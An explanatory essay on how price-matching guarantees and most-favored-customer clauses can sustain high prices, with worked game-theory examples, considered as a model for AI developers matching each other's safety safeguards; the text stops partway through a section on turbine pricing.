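# Price-Matching Guarantees and Most-Favored-Customer Clauses as Models for Matching AI Safeguards

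## Price promises, safety promises and the question that links them

A price-matching guarantee is a seller's promise to charge a customer no more than a rival's lower price. A shop that sells a television for $500 under such a guarantee will accept $450 from a customer who shows that another shop charges $450. Such guarantees are common in retail. *The Collusive Efficacy of Competition Clauses in Bertrand Markets with Capacity-Constrained Retailers* (Trost, 2021) mentions consumer electronics, car parts, home-improvement goods and glasses.

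Since the early 1980s, economists have suspected that a promise to match a rival's price can keep prices high, although it looks like keen competition to shoppers and sometimes may be. Suppose two shops charge $500 for the same item, and one promises to match the other's price. The other shop would cut its price to $450 mainly to win customers from its rival. If the rival matches the cut at once, those customers stay where they are, and the shop that cut first earns less on sales it would have made anyway. Expecting this, it may never cut its price, and both shops go on charging $500.

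An AI developer's safeguards are the measures it takes against severe harm from its models, including security, use restrictions, monitoring and delay. Some developers tie their safeguards to those of their rivals, either reserving the right to lower them when a rival's are lower or promising to raise them when a rival's are higher. If a shop is less likely to cut a price when its rival will match the cut, a developer might be less likely to weaken its safeguards when its rivals will do the same. How plausible this is depends on the details of the pricing argument and how many of them also apply to safeguards.

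### Why two sellers undercut each other

Salop (1982), in *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, considers the problem with two firms that have equal costs, sell competing products and face no threat from new entrants. He calls them Ethyl and DuPont, after two makers of a petrol additive in a case he had worked on at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies. In each period, each firm chooses a high or a low price. The profits below are his illustrative numbers.

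| | DuPont charges the high price | DuPont charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethyl charges the high price** | Ethyl 100, DuPont 100 | Ethyl −10, DuPont 140 |
| **Ethyl charges the low price** | Ethyl 140, DuPont −10 | Ethyl 70, DuPont 70 |

If DuPont charges the high price, Ethyl earns 100 by doing the same and 140 by undercutting DuPont with the low price. If DuPont charges the low price, Ethyl loses 10 by charging the high price and earns 70 by charging the low one. Ethyl does better with the low price whatever DuPont does, and the same is true for DuPont. So both charge the low price and earn 70, although both would have earned 100 if they had both charged the high price. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party makes the best choice for itself given what the other does, but both end up worse off than they needed to be.

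A binding contract to charge the high price would get the firms out of the dilemma, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors to sign one.

Real sellers also compete more than once, which helps them a little. When DuPont notices Ethyl's cut, it has good reason to match it, since matching raises its own profit from −10 to 70. Ethyl's profit then falls from 140 to 70. Compared with leaving the price alone, Ethyl gains 40 in every period in which its cut goes unanswered and loses 30 in every period in which both firms charge the low price. Suppose each period is a month, and both firms charge the low price for three months before returning to the high one. If DuPont takes three months to react, Ethyl comes out 30 ahead. If DuPont takes one month, Ethyl ends up 50 behind. Salop also notes a difficulty raised by the lawyer and economist Richard Posner, which is that the easier it is for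 the firms to return to the high price, the less a cut costs and the more tempting it becomes.

The dilemma also discourages price increases. If both firms start with profits of 70 and Ethyl raises its price first, Ethyl's profit falls to −10 while DuPont's rises to 140, and DuPont would like the arrangement to last. Ethyl may well reverse the increase or never attempt it.

### The clauses and what to call them

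Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers hold prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. In *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) examine when firms can reach collusive profits without communicating and when they would have to talk. Salop stresses that tacit collusion can fail even among a handful of firms in an industry closed to newcomers.

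Firms may therefore need help to collude tacitly. A facilitating practice is a business practice that makes such collusion easier to reach or maintain. In a submission to the OECD (2007), the US antitrust agencies used a slightly wider definition that also covers coordination on matters other than price. They said they judge such practices case by case because the same practice may bring efficiencies.

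Salop distinguishes two ways a practice can help firms keep prices up. It may get information to sellers faster, so that a firm has less time to profit from a price cut before its rivals respond. Or it may change how much the cut earns. Suppose each firm signs a contract with a third party to pay a penalty of 50 whenever it makes a price cut that its rival does not match. Undercutting now yields 90 instead of 140, which is less than the 100 from leaving the price alone. Salop adds that the economic effect is the same whether or not the firms adopted the practice to keep prices up, though a court may care about their intent.

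Clauses in ordinary sales contracts can have a similar effect. A price-matching guarantee, also called a meeting-competition clause, ties a seller's price to its rivals' prices. Under a "meet or release" clause, the seller may either match a rival's offer or let the customer buy elsewhere, while under a no-release clause it has to match. Some sellers match only the rivals they name. Trost gives the example of the online retailer Zulily, which promised to match Amazon and Walmart. Salop points out that when both firms in the table give no-release guarantees, neither can end up alone at the low price, which leaves only the outcomes with equal prices, 100 each or 70 each.

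A most-favored-customer clause is a seller's promise to give a customer any lower price it gives another customer. *The Anticompetitive Potential of MFNs* (Nieberding, 2014) describes two versions. A retroactive clause gives the buyer a refund if future buyers pay less, and a contemporaneous clause gives the buyer the same low price that other buyers are getting now. Both make discounts more expensive for the seller, and *Antitrust Enforcement Against Platform MFNs* (2018) cites strong theoretical reasons to expect prices to rise as a result, even though the clause seems to favor the buyer.

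Writers use the names of these clauses inconsistently. Most-favored-customer clauses are also called "most-favored-nation clauses" or "MFNs", a term borrowed from trade treaties, and Nieberding's account of a typical MFN includes a promise to match another seller's price. Hviid (2015), in *Vertical Agreements Between Suppliers and Retailers That Specify a Relative Price Relationship*, objects that contract terms linking the prices of competing products or competing retailers are usually called most-favored-nation clauses, although they behave more like price matching. A useful way to distinguish the clauses is by whose lower price triggers them, which is a rival's for a price-matching guarantee and the seller's own for a most-favored-customer clause.

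Buyers have reason to accept either clause even if it keeps prices up, because each gets a valuable kind of insurance against having paid too much. The harm comes from weakening the seller's incentive to cut prices, and it is spread over all buyers, so no single buyer has much reason to refuse. Salop suggests that a court might call this a "free rider" effect in reverse.

US law also has a similarly named but different "meeting competition" defense. Under the Robinson-Patman Act, a seller that charges competing buyers different prices for the same goods may be breaking the law if this could injure competition. According to the FTC's guide to the Act, the seller can defend itself on the ground that it gave the lower price in good faith to meet a competitor's price. In *Standard Oil v. FTC* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this defense is absolute, meaning it protects a seller that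 met a lawful and equally low price even if the discount injured competition.

The defense excuses a discount after the seller has given it. It doesn't commit the seller to anything, and customers can't use it to demand a lower price. A price-matching guarantee commits the seller in advance, and it can deter rivals only because they know about it.

### Where the idea came from

Trost credits two works with starting the debate, one by the economist George Hay in 1982 and one by Salop. Salop presented an early version of his paper at a symposium in Ottawa in May 1982 and circulated it that August as an FTC working paper. Most later authors cite the printed chapter, Salop (1986), *Practices that (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Co-ordination*. The idea grew partly out of litigation. Salop drew on the case against Ethyl and DuPont and on the Justice Department's allegation in the 1970s that General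 Electric and Westinghouse had used most-favored-customer clauses to coordinate turbine generator prices.

Both men were suspicious of price promises. Other economists have since strongly disagreed, arguing that the guarantees often fail to sustain high prices or that shops offer them for other reasons, such as to signal low prices to customers who have not compared shops. Salop made no overall judgment on whether the clauses do more harm than good, and wanted antitrust authorities to look at each case.

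### From prices to safeguards

If two AI developers take the place of Ethyl and DuPont, strong safeguards at both correspond to the high price, and weakening safeguards corresponds to cutting the price. If only one developer weakens its safeguards, it might release its model sooner, spend less, or refuse fewer requests, and so win business from the other. If both do, neither gains an advantage.

It is unclear whether the payoffs look like this. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that safeguards can be costly and slow to put in place, which would tempt developers to cut them. They also note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff. If that reputation is worth more to a developer than the money and time saved by cutting safeguards, the developer has no reason to undercut its competitors and does not need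 to be deterred.

As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle severe risks. At least six of the thirteen referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of the six left themselves room to match down, meaning to lower their safeguards because a rival's are lower. (Matching up is the reverse, raising one's safeguards because a rival's are higher.)

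Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that gave reasons for their provisions, cited marginal risk rather than deterrence. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, here the risk that rivals' models already pose. They argue that once a rival has an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a developer's stricter safeguards no longer reduce total risk by much. Williams and colleagues doubt this and fear that such provisions will gradually weaken standards.

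Deterrence would thus be a by-product that the developers never claimed. By Salop's reasoning, the lack of intent matters little as long as rivals expect a match. But rivals have less reason to expect one from a developer that has only reserved the right to match than from a shop that has guaranteed it. Customers can enforce a shop's guarantee, in court if necessary, whereas a developer may decide not to use its right.

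Price promises and safety promises also differ greatly in who gets hurt. In Salop's example, the firms together earn 200 at the high price and 140 at the low one, but the high price hurts buyers, which is why antitrust agencies worry about these clauses. High safeguards may subject users to delays and refused requests, but they may also benefit the public, most of whom buy nothing from the developer, by lowering the chance of severe harm. So an arrangement that a competition authority would like to break up in a market for televisions might be worth keeping among AI developers.

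Shoppers get cheap televisions when a price-matching guarantee fails to deter price cuts and every store lowers its prices. But if developers threaten to match a rival's weaker safeguards and the threat fails to deter the rival, carrying it out leaves the public with weaker safeguards from all of them.

### What a matching clause needs in order to deter

Four conditions have to hold before a matching clause will discourage a cut, whether in prices or in safeguards.

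1. Rivals see the cut. A secret discount can go unmatched for as long as it stays secret. Price-matching guarantees partly solve this for sellers, because a customer who wants the match has to report the rival's offer.

2. Rivals answer quickly. In Salop's example every month of delay is worth 40 to the firm that cut, and a long enough delay pays for the price war that follows.

3. Rivals answer in full. If some of the advantage survives the match, the cut may still pay. In shops the usual culprit is the hassle cost, the time and trouble a customer spends to claim a price match. A customer who would have to find the right salesperson and produce proof of the lower price may prefer to walk over to the cheaper shop.

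4. The party tempted to cut prefers the high common level to the low one. Ethyl holds back because a matched cut would take it from 100 to 70. If Ethyl expected to earn 110 with both firms at the low price, say because its costs were lower than DuPont's, it would cut even if it knew for certain that DuPont would match within the hour. A developer that expects to come out ahead when everyone has weak safeguards is in the same position, and no promise to match will hold it back.

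## How a price-matching guarantee removes the gain from undercutting

The argument is easiest to follow in a market where rivals see every price cut and match it immediately and in full. Two sellers offer the same product, and each unit costs them $20. At a price of p dollars, buyers want 100 − p units in total. Every buyer knows both prices and buys from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, each seller makes half the sales.

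When both sellers charge the same price p, their joint profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), the margin on each unit times the number of units sold. It is largest at $60, halfway between the $20 unit cost and the $100 price at which nobody buys. At $60 they sell 40 units with a margin of $40 each, for a total profit of $1,600, or $800 per seller.

### The same cut with and without guarantees

Suppose neither seller has given a guarantee, and one cuts its price to $59. It attracts every buyer, sells 41 units at a margin of $39 each, and earns $1,599, almost twice what it earned before, while its rival earns nothing. The rival can then win all the buyers by charging $58, and earn $1,596. At any price above $20, a seller can charge slightly less and earn nearly the whole profit instead of half, so the undercutting stops only at $20, when there is no profit left. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

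Now suppose both sellers have promised to match each other's prices. If one cuts to $59, buyers can get $59 from either seller and have no reason to switch. Each seller makes 20.5 sales at a margin of $39 and earns $799.50. The seller that cut its price earned $800 before, so it loses 50 cents. It would lose more with a deeper cut, since each seller earns $750 at a price of $50 and $600 at $40.

A fifty-cent loss is a weak deterrent. Joint profit peaks at $60, so a small move away from that price hardly changes it, and the guarantee works almost entirely by preventing the cutter from winning its rival's customers. If the cutter could still take a single unit of sales from its rival, that unit would bring in $39 and make the cut profitable. This is why hassle costs, offers to beat a rival's price, and differences in the sellers' costs can weaken the argument so much.

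### Which price the sellers settle on

Guarantees can also sustain prices other than $60. Suppose both sellers post $45 and promise to match. If one cuts its price, both earn less. If one raises its price, nothing changes, because it still has to sell at $45. Neither can gain by changing its price alone, so these prices are a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of every common price from $20 to $60, but not of higher ones. If both post $70, they earn $750 each, and either could raise both profits to $800 by cutting to $60. Edlin and Emch (1997), in *The Welfare Losses From Price Matching Policies*, find a similar range in a model with any number of sellers.

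The guarantees make a high price possible, but the competitive price remains possible too. Comparing a seller's profits at different posted prices shows why sellers might end up at $60. Once both match, each gets half the profit at the lower posted price.

| Seller's own posted price | Rival posts $40 | Rival posts $60 | Rival posts $70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$40** | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| **$60** | $600 | $800 | $800 |
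| **$70** | $600 | $800 | $750 |

Posting $60 earns at least as much as the alternatives in every column. The same is true for prices outside the table. If the rival posts less than $60, the rival's price determines what both sellers earn, and posting an even lower price only reduces those earnings. If the rival posts $60 or more, posting $60 earns $800, the most either seller can get while both match. Posting $60 is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than any other price and sometimes does better.

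The higher price is only weakly better because a seller that is certain its rival will post $40 earns $600 whether it posts $40, $60 or anything in between. It has no incentive to raise its price, but it also loses nothing by trying $60. With a guarantee, a seller can raise its price first and keep its customers while it waits for the other to follow. In Salop's example without guarantees, Ethyl's profit fell from 70 to −10 when it raised its price first.

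### Why a seller would give the guarantee

The sellers adopt the guarantee by choice. Edlin and Emch, drawing on Christopher Doyle's 1988 work, derive the high price by eliminating inferior choices one after another. For the two sellers here, the argument has three steps.

1. No seller posts a price below $20, since it would lose money on every unit.

2. Whatever price a seller posts, it does at least as well with a guarantee as without one. If its rival is cheaper, the guarantee keeps half the sales at the rival's price, where otherwise it would have none. If its rival is not cheaper, no customer has anything to claim.

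3. Once both sellers match, $60 is the best price to post, as in the table.

The last step requires joint profit to rise to a single peak and then fall, as it does here. A seller following this reasoning may adopt the guarantee just to avoid losing customers to a cheaper shop, without any thought of collusion.

But each guarantee protects only the seller that gives it. Suppose both sellers charge $60 but only the first has promised to match. The second can't gain by cutting to $59, but the first can, because it will take the second seller's customers and earn the full $1,599. Trost (2022), in *Unraveling the Spreading Pattern of Collusively Effective Competition Clauses*, points out that in Doyle's model a single seller with a high price and no guarantee is enough to start the usual undercutting. He also notes that this fits poorly with real markets, where usually few retailers, if any, give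 guarantees.

Terrence Belton avoided the problem in 1987 by letting two sellers choose in turn. The first posts $60 and promises to match any lower price, and the second sets its price knowing this. If the second charges less than $60, the first matches it, and the second is left with less than $800. If the second charges more than $60, it sells nothing unless it also promises to match, in which case it sells at $60 anyway. So it posts $60, as the first seller expected. One guarantee is enough here only because the first seller can't later undercut the second. Edlin and Emch think similar arguments might work with more than two sellers, but warn that the result depends on the timing.

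In Trost's own model, retailers with limited capacity first choose their guarantees and then compete on price repeatedly. A high price can survive even if some retailers offer no guarantee, and those with the largest capacities have the most reason to offer one. If at least two retailers could each supply the whole market at the competitive price, guarantees from the two largest are enough to sustain the high price. Trost suggests that authorities look more closely at markets with this pattern.

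Gill and Thanassoulis study markets in which some customers haggle and others pay the posted price. If there are enough hagglers, there is an equilibrium in which both firms commit to matching each other's posted price but not beating it. Profits rise because matching weakens competition for the hagglers. They also find that letting sales staff bargain freely is always an equilibrium, so firms may not choose the guarantee even when it would earn them more.

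### Buyers who do not compare prices

The analysis so far has assumed that every buyer knows both prices. Edlin (1997), in *Do Guaranteed-Low-Price Policies Guarantee High Prices*, drops this assumption. He argues that earlier writers concentrated on how a guarantee affects rivals and mostly neglected how it affects the seller offering it.

The two sellers again both charge $40 and promise to match, but now a few buyers go to the nearest shop without checking the other. If one seller raises its posted price to $60, buyers who compare prices claim the match and still buy from it at $40. Those who don't compare pay $60 if they still want the product at that price. The seller earns more than before, and its rival has the same reason to raise its price. Once the rival does, neither seller posts a $40 price, so buyers who compare can no longer claim it.

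Edlin and Emch see the presence of a few uninformed buyers as perhaps the strongest reason to expect the high price. A seller whose rival charges $40 gains nothing by posting $60 when all buyers are informed, but it can gain when a few are not, and the high price is then the only equilibrium in their model.

A seller can also separate informed buyers from uninformed ones without promising to match prices. Corcoran, in *Guaranteeing High Prices by Guaranteeing the Lowest Price*, recounts how Amazon used cookies to see which shoppers had looked at competitors' sites, and quoted those shoppers a competitive price. Amazon did this without telling anyone, and offered refunds after customers found out and got angry. Such a practice can't deter undercutting by a rival that doesn't know about it.

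### When a new seller enters

High prices normally attract new sellers, who undercut the established ones and bring prices down. Edlin argues that a price-matching guarantee lets an established seller match a new seller's price for some buyers while keeping its high price for most.

Say the established seller has 20 customers who each buy one unit at $60. An entrant offers the same product for $50, and four of the 20 hear about it. Leaving aside any extra sales at the lower price, the established seller's profits would be as follows.

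| Response to the entrant | Calculation | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignore it** | 16 × $40 | $640 |
| **Cut the price to $50 for everyone** | 20 × $30 | $600 |
| **Match for those who ask** | 16 × $40 + 4 × $30 | $760 |

Without a guarantee, the established seller does better to ignore the entrant and let the four customers go, and an entrant that foresees this can count on winning them. With a guarantee, the four pay $50 where they already shop, so the entrant wins none of them. Edlin compares this to Cold War nuclear deterrence, because a seller holds back when it is sure of a swift response. Advertised guarantees provide that assurance at little cost, because only well-informed customers get the lower price.

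Answering an entrant with a general price cut is more expensive. *Above-Cost Predatory Pricing* (Edlin, 2002) gives the example of Vanguard Airlines, which began flying between Kansas City and Dallas at low fares. American Airlines quickly matched those fares, cutting its own by more than 25%.

Guarantees don't necessarily keep a third seller out. If it posts $60 alongside two matching sellers, it gets a third of $1,600, or about $533. If it posts $50 and the others match, it gets a third of $1,500, or $500. So it has reason to enter and to charge $60.

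Edlin and Emch extend this reasoning to the entry of new sellers. If opening a shop costs $100, sellers keep entering until 16 of them share the $1,600 and each just covers that cost. The price is still $60, the same as a monopolist would charge, but the sellers make no profit because they have spent the money on opening shops that the market didn't need.

Edlin and Emch estimate how much price matching could cost society by supposing that two American markets were competitive in 1993 and then switched to it. In wholesale gasoline, a market of about $79 billion, the loss would be $30.2 billion, compared with $11.5 billion under a monopoly. In air travel, it would be $16.2 billion, compared with $11.4 billion. They intend both price-matching figures as worst cases. Sellers who can't win business by cutting prices may compete on quality instead, they say, in which case some of the money counted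 as lost would benefit buyers.

A high price is ordinarily harder to hold when there are more sellers, because each has more customers to win by undercutting. In Corcoran's example, ten firms each sell ten units at $25 with a unit cost of $19, earning $60 each. A firm that cuts its price to $24 and takes the whole market earns at least $500. If the other nine match the cut, it earns between $50 and $60. Price-matching guarantees therefore remove the gain from undercutting as completely as they do in a market of two, even though the gain would otherwise be larger. For this reason, Edlin worries about the guarantees even in markets with too many sellers for tacit collusion, which antitrust authorities would normally leave alone.

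### Matching without a contract

In 1939, before the work on guarantees, the American economist Paul Sweezy suggested that a seller with few rivals expects them to follow a price cut but not a price rise. The seller would then win few customers by cutting its price and lose many by raising it, so it tends to leave the price where it is. On a graph, the demand for its product has a kink at the current price. With the two sellers above, any common price from $20 to $60 would stay in place, the same range as with guarantees.

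The kinked-demand model doesn't explain how the price reached its current level or why rivals match price cuts but not increases. A guarantee explains only why they match cuts, since a seller that has promised to match must do so. In Sweezy's model, a seller that raises its price alone loses customers, but with a guarantee it keeps those who claim the match.

Lu and Wright (2010), in *Tacit collusion with price-matching punishments*, explain why firms might match price cuts without a contract that commits them to it. In their model, firms compete repeatedly and, roughly speaking, match the lowest price that any firm set in the previous period. Lu and Wright work out when it is in every firm's interest to keep doing this, and find that it can support collusive prices, though always below the monopoly price.

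A variation on the two-seller example helps explain why. In this version, the products differ a little, so a seller that is $1 cheaper takes one unit of sales from its rival instead of the whole market. If neither seller expected the other to match, the price would settle at $40. At $60 each earns $800, as before. Cutting to $59 brings in $838.50 for one period, after which the rival matches and each earns $799.50. The seller gains $38.50 once and then loses 50 cents a period, so the losses take 77 periods to cancel the gain, and few sellers are that patient. At $50, a $1 cut gains $18.50 once and then loses $10.50 a period, so two periods of matching more than cancel the gain.

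A delay in matching is far more damaging when the products are identical. A seller that cuts its price from $60 to $59 takes the whole market for one period and gains $799. After its rival matches the cut, the seller's lower profits take 1,598 periods to cancel that gain. A guarantee that takes effect on the day of the cut prevents the gain.

*Collusive price rigidity under price-matching punishments* (Garrod, 2012) extends the approach to firms whose costs vary randomly between two levels. If the two levels are close enough, the best collusive price stays the same when costs change. This result supports Sweezy's idea of a price that sticks, and the model also predicts how high that price will be, which his theory did not.

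The effect doesn't depend on a particular matching rule. Farrell (2023), in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects*, notes that a seller also has more incentive to raise its price if it expects rivals to raise theirs too, and that similar mechanisms can harm customers in ways other than price.

### Customers as enforcers

Without a guarantee, a seller that expects its rivals to match a price cut may be wrong, because they may not notice it or may decide that the few customers at stake aren't worth a lower price for everyone. A guarantee makes matching depend much less on what rivals notice or decide, because they owe the difference to any customer who finds and reports the lower price.

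Salop stresses that buyers have an incentive to check that the seller keeps its promise, and to pay to enforce it, because they can collect damages if the seller breaks it. Buyers may also be better able than competing sellers to discover discounts. The more effective the enforcement, the more seriously rivals will take the promise.

Some sellers spare their customers the work of searching for lower prices and claiming a match. Edlin and Emch give the example of Tweeter, a New England electronics firm that checked other shops' prices after a sale and sent refunds to customers who could have paid less. Dealers on the NASDAQ stock market also bore the cost of matching. Even with such sellers, someone still receives a payment and would notice if it stopped.

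Each seller makes its promise to its own customers, so sellers never have to agree with one another. This makes the guarantees hard to challenge under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which targets monopolization and agreements in restraint of trade. Edlin would treat the agreement between seller and buyer as the restraint on competition. He argues that if the law banned matched sales, sellers would have to quote low prices from the start to avoid losing customers. He would also deny the "meeting competition" defense, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Standard Oil*, to a seller whose matching injures competition among sellers. Corcoran, by contrast, thinks the effects of the guarantees are too uncertain for courts to judge and would leave any restriction to the legislature.

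## How a most-favored-customer clause makes a seller pay for its own price cuts

A most-favored-customer clause discourages price cuts by the seller that gives it, while a price-matching guarantee discourages cuts by that seller's rivals. For example, a seller with a unit cost of $20 might have sold 100 units last month at $60 and promised each buyer a refund of the difference if its price fell this month.

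If the seller keeps its price at $60, it sells another 100 units and earns $4,000. At $55 it would sell 125 units and earn $4,375, which is $375 more. But it would also owe $5 to each of last month's 100 buyers, and that $500 in refunds would leave it $125 worse off. A smaller cut also loses money. If each dollar off brings in five more buyers, a $1 cut adds $95 to this month's profit and costs $100 in refunds.

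The seller owes the refunds whether its rival matches the price cut, ignores it or never hears of it. If the rival matched it at once and sales stayed at 100 units, the seller would lose $500 on this month's sales and another $500 in refunds. As with price matching, enforcement is up to customers. Earlier buyers have to find out about the cut and claim their refunds. Salop notes that a contract can make this easier by letting the buyer inspect the seller's books. The counterpart for safeguards would be a developer that owes its existing customers something whenever it weakens its safeguards, whatever other developers do.

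The size of the penalty depends on past sales. If the seller had sold only 50 units last month, the refunds would have cost $250 and the price cut would have been profitable. The clause therefore restrains a seller less when its sales are growing quickly, and doesn't restrain one that has just opened. It can also discourage price cuts that would benefit every seller. If costs fall and the most profitable common price falls with them, sellers that gave the clause have to pay refunds when they lower their prices to that level. Salop counts this as one of the clause's costs to sellers.

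### Why one seller would bind itself

Cooper (1986), in *Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Tacit Collusion*, showed that a seller can benefit from making its own price cuts expensive, even though this seems to leave it vulnerable to its rival. In his model, two firms set prices in two successive periods, and either can promise its first-period customers a refund if it charges less in the second. He found that the promise lets both firms charge more and earn more, and that at least one of them will make it.

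In a simple example, two sellers, A and B, each have a unit cost of $20 and share 80 buyers a month. Their products differ a little, so a price difference of $1 moves only two buyers to the cheaper seller. Without any clause, each charges $40, sells 40 units and earns $800. Neither can earn more by changing its price alone, since charging $39 or $41 would earn it $798.

Now A offers the clause and charges $44 in the first month. B's most profitable response is $42, which still undercuts A but is higher than B's earlier price because A now charges more. A sells 36 units that month. In the second month, a cut to $43 would add $10 to A's profit before refunds, but A would owe $1 on each of those 36 units, so it stays at $44. B can predict this and stays at $42.

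| | A's price | A's monthly profit | B's price | B's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No clause** | $40 | $800 | $40 | $800 |
| **Only A gives the clause** | $44 | $864 | $42 | $968 |

With B at $42, A would earn $882 in the first month by charging $41, $18 more than it earns at $44. But B would then expect A to charge $41 in the second month too, and would lower its own price to $40.50, leaving A with $819 that month. By charging $44, A gives up $18 in the first month to gain $45 in the second.

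B gains more than A because its competitor now charges more and B hasn't bound itself. B takes four of A's buyers and earns a higher margin on the 40 it already had. Each seller would therefore prefer the other to give the clause, but A still does better by giving it alone than if neither did.

Salop illustrates Cooper's result with the Ethyl and DuPont payoffs, to which he adds a middle price. Ethyl pays a penalty of 50 for any cut from its initial price, even if DuPont matches the cut, so Ethyl stays at the high price and DuPont charges the middle one. Compared with both firms charging the low price, Ethyl's profit rises from 70 to 80 and DuPont's from 70 to 130.

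Adding a second clause may not raise prices further. Neilson and Winter (1993), in *Bilateral Most-Favored-Customer Pricing and Collusion*, found that in a two-period model of this kind there is usually no equilibrium in which both firms adopt the clause. The example suggests why. A charged $44 in the first month only because a lower price would have brought down B's price in the second. If B has also given the clause, the refunds it would owe already discourage it from cutting its price in the second month. A can then charge $41 in both months and earn $882 in each. B is similarly tempted to undercut in the first month, when neither seller owes refunds yet, so prices fall back towards $40.

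The exception is a market where at least one firm's sales depend more on its rival's price than on its own. Neilson and Winter call this assumption restrictive and unappealing, and it is hard to think of a shop whose customers respond more to a competitor's price than to the shop's own.

### A bound seller is slow to answer a rival

The refunds that discourage a seller from cutting its price first also discourage it from matching a rival's cut. Suppose the seller that sold 100 units at $60 last month now has a rival that cuts its price to $55 and will take 20 of its customers if it does nothing. Ignoring the cut would leave it with 80 sales and a profit of $3,200. Without the clause, it would match the cut, keep all 100 sales and earn $3,500. With the clause, matching also costs $500 in refunds, which reduces the profit to $3,000. The seller therefore keeps its price at $60 and loses the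 20 customers, and a rival that expects this has less to fear from cutting its price.

This is a serious drawback for sellers trying to keep prices up, since tacit collusion normally depends on the threat that rivals will retaliate against a price cut. In Cooper's model, the seller that adopts the clause profits despite this drawback, but in other circumstances it may not.

Salop works through one such case using contemporaneous clauses, which apply only to prices charged at the same time. These clauses penalize selective discounts, meaning low prices offered to a few customers, but not a general price cut, because every customer then pays the same price. Selective discounts are also harder for rivals to notice, so competition among sellers that all list the same high price often starts with them. In his numerical example, the outcome depends on which firms have given their customers the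 clause.

| Who gives the clause | Ethyl's profit | DuPont's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither firm** | 85 | 85 |
| **Ethyl only** | 80 | 130 |
| **Both firms** | 100 | 100 |

When neither firm has the clause, both offer selective discounts. If only Ethyl has it, DuPont still discounts to some of Ethyl's customers. Ethyl can respond only by lowering its price to everyone, which would reduce its profit to 60, so it accepts the discounts and earns 80. When both have the clause, neither can discount selectively. Either firm could still cut its price to everyone, but the other would easily see the cut and match it, so both stay at the high price.

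In Cooper's model, a firm gains by adopting the clause alone, but in Salop's example Ethyl loses 5 by doing so. Joint adoption fails in Neilson and Winter's model, while in Salop's example it gives the two firms their best joint result. Much of the difference comes from which price cuts the clause penalizes. A retroactive clause makes every later price cut expensive, including one made in retaliation. A contemporaneous clause blocks discounts that are hard to detect but leaves a seller free to respond with a general cut. Salop also assumes that the other firm quickly notices and matches a general cut, so sellers with contemporaneous clauses still depend partly on each other's reactions.

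### Buyers who can wait for a better price

Someone buying a refrigerator can often wait if a price cut seems likely. Schnitzer (1994), in *Dynamic duopoly with best-price clauses*, studied two sellers of the same durable product whose customers can wait in this way. She compared most-favored-customer clauses with "meet or release" clauses, which in her model entitle a customer to a refund if the other seller charges less in the next period.

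The simplest version has two periods, and all the buyers are in the market from the start. In the two-seller market used earlier, each unit costs $20 to make and buyers demand 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Suppose both sellers give most-favored-customer clauses, charge $60 in the first period and sell 20 units each. People who would buy only at a lower price are still waiting. A seller that cuts to $59 in the second period sells one more unit, at a margin of $39, and refunds $1 to each of its 20 earlier buyers. The cut raises its profit by $19, so the $60 price can't last.

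At $45, each seller has already made 27.5 sales. A cut to $44 again brings one more sale, but that sale earns $24 and the refunds cost $27.50. The highest price at which no cut is profitable is about $46.67. This is the Cournot price, which would result if the two sellers chose how much to produce rather than what to charge. It lies between the competitive price of $20 and the monopoly price of $60. Schnitzer proved that the clauses can't sustain joint profits above the Cournot level, and that both sellers have to offer them. A seller without the clause owes no refunds, so it will always cut its price in the second period to win the remaining buyers. In Cooper's model, one seller's clause is enough because the products differ, so a slightly cheaper rival takes only some of the customers.

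The arrangement collapses if new buyers arrive in the second period. Say both sellers charged $45, and 55 new buyers are willing to pay that. A seller that cuts its price by one cent wins all 55 instead of half of them, and pays about 28 cents in refunds. The other seller has the same incentive, so they undercut each other until the price reaches $20. Buyers in the first period expect this and wait, so neither seller makes a profit in either period.

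A "meet or release" clause can do much better, even if only one seller gives it. Suppose A gives the clause and both sellers charge $60. If B cuts its price to $55, everyone expects a price war to bring prices down to $20 in the next period. A customer who buys from B now pays $55 and gets nothing back, while one who buys from A pays $60 and later gets $40 back. All the customers therefore buy from A, and B sells nothing at its lower price. A has no reason to start a war either, because the clause leaves a seller "at the mercy of his competitor", as Schnitzer puts it, and B's later price would force A to refund everything it had earned.

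With a most-favored-customer clause, the sellers can charge the monopoly price in every period but the last, and they earn monopoly profits in all but the last three. Nothing prevents a price war in the final period, before a new model replaces the old one. The sellers still earn the early profits because early customers are unwilling to wait for the price war.

The result is fragile. If the sellers choose their clauses and prices at the same time, at least two of them must offer the clause. Customers must also respond to a low price at one shop by paying more at the other, because they expect a price war and a refund. Industrial buyers with long contracts might reason this way, but few people shopping for a refrigerator would.

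Holt and Scheffman's *The Effects of Advance Notice and Best-Price Policies* (1985) examines contracts that combine a "meet or release" clause, a most-favored-customer clause, and a promise to announce list-price increases in advance. The major producers in the Ethyl case generally used this combination, with 30 days' notice. The "meet or release" clause lets a seller keep its customers by matching a rival's lower price, and the most-favored-customer clause obliges the rival to extend its discount to all its customers. A price cut therefore wins the rival few customers and costs it a lot. Holt and Scheffman found that prices could stay above the competitive level under some conditions, but never above the Cournot price, because beyond that point some seller always gains by offering a discount.

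### Turbines, a laboratory market and Medicaid

A large steam turbine takes many months to build, so an electric utility that orders one risks seeing a later customer pay less for a similar machine. In 1963, General Electric began promising that any price cut would also apply to orders from the previous six months. Westinghouse adopted the same policy.

According to Holt and Scheffman, the Justice Department suspected the two companies of using the clauses to coordinate prices. In 1976 it obtained a change to a 1962 court settlement with the electrical equipment makers, reached after an earlier price-fixing conspiracy. The new terms barred the companies from using most-favored-customer clauses and several other pricing practices. Because the companies settled, no court had to decide how the clauses had affected prices. We also can't separate the effect of the clauses from that of the other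 practices, or from the habits of two companies with a history of collusion.

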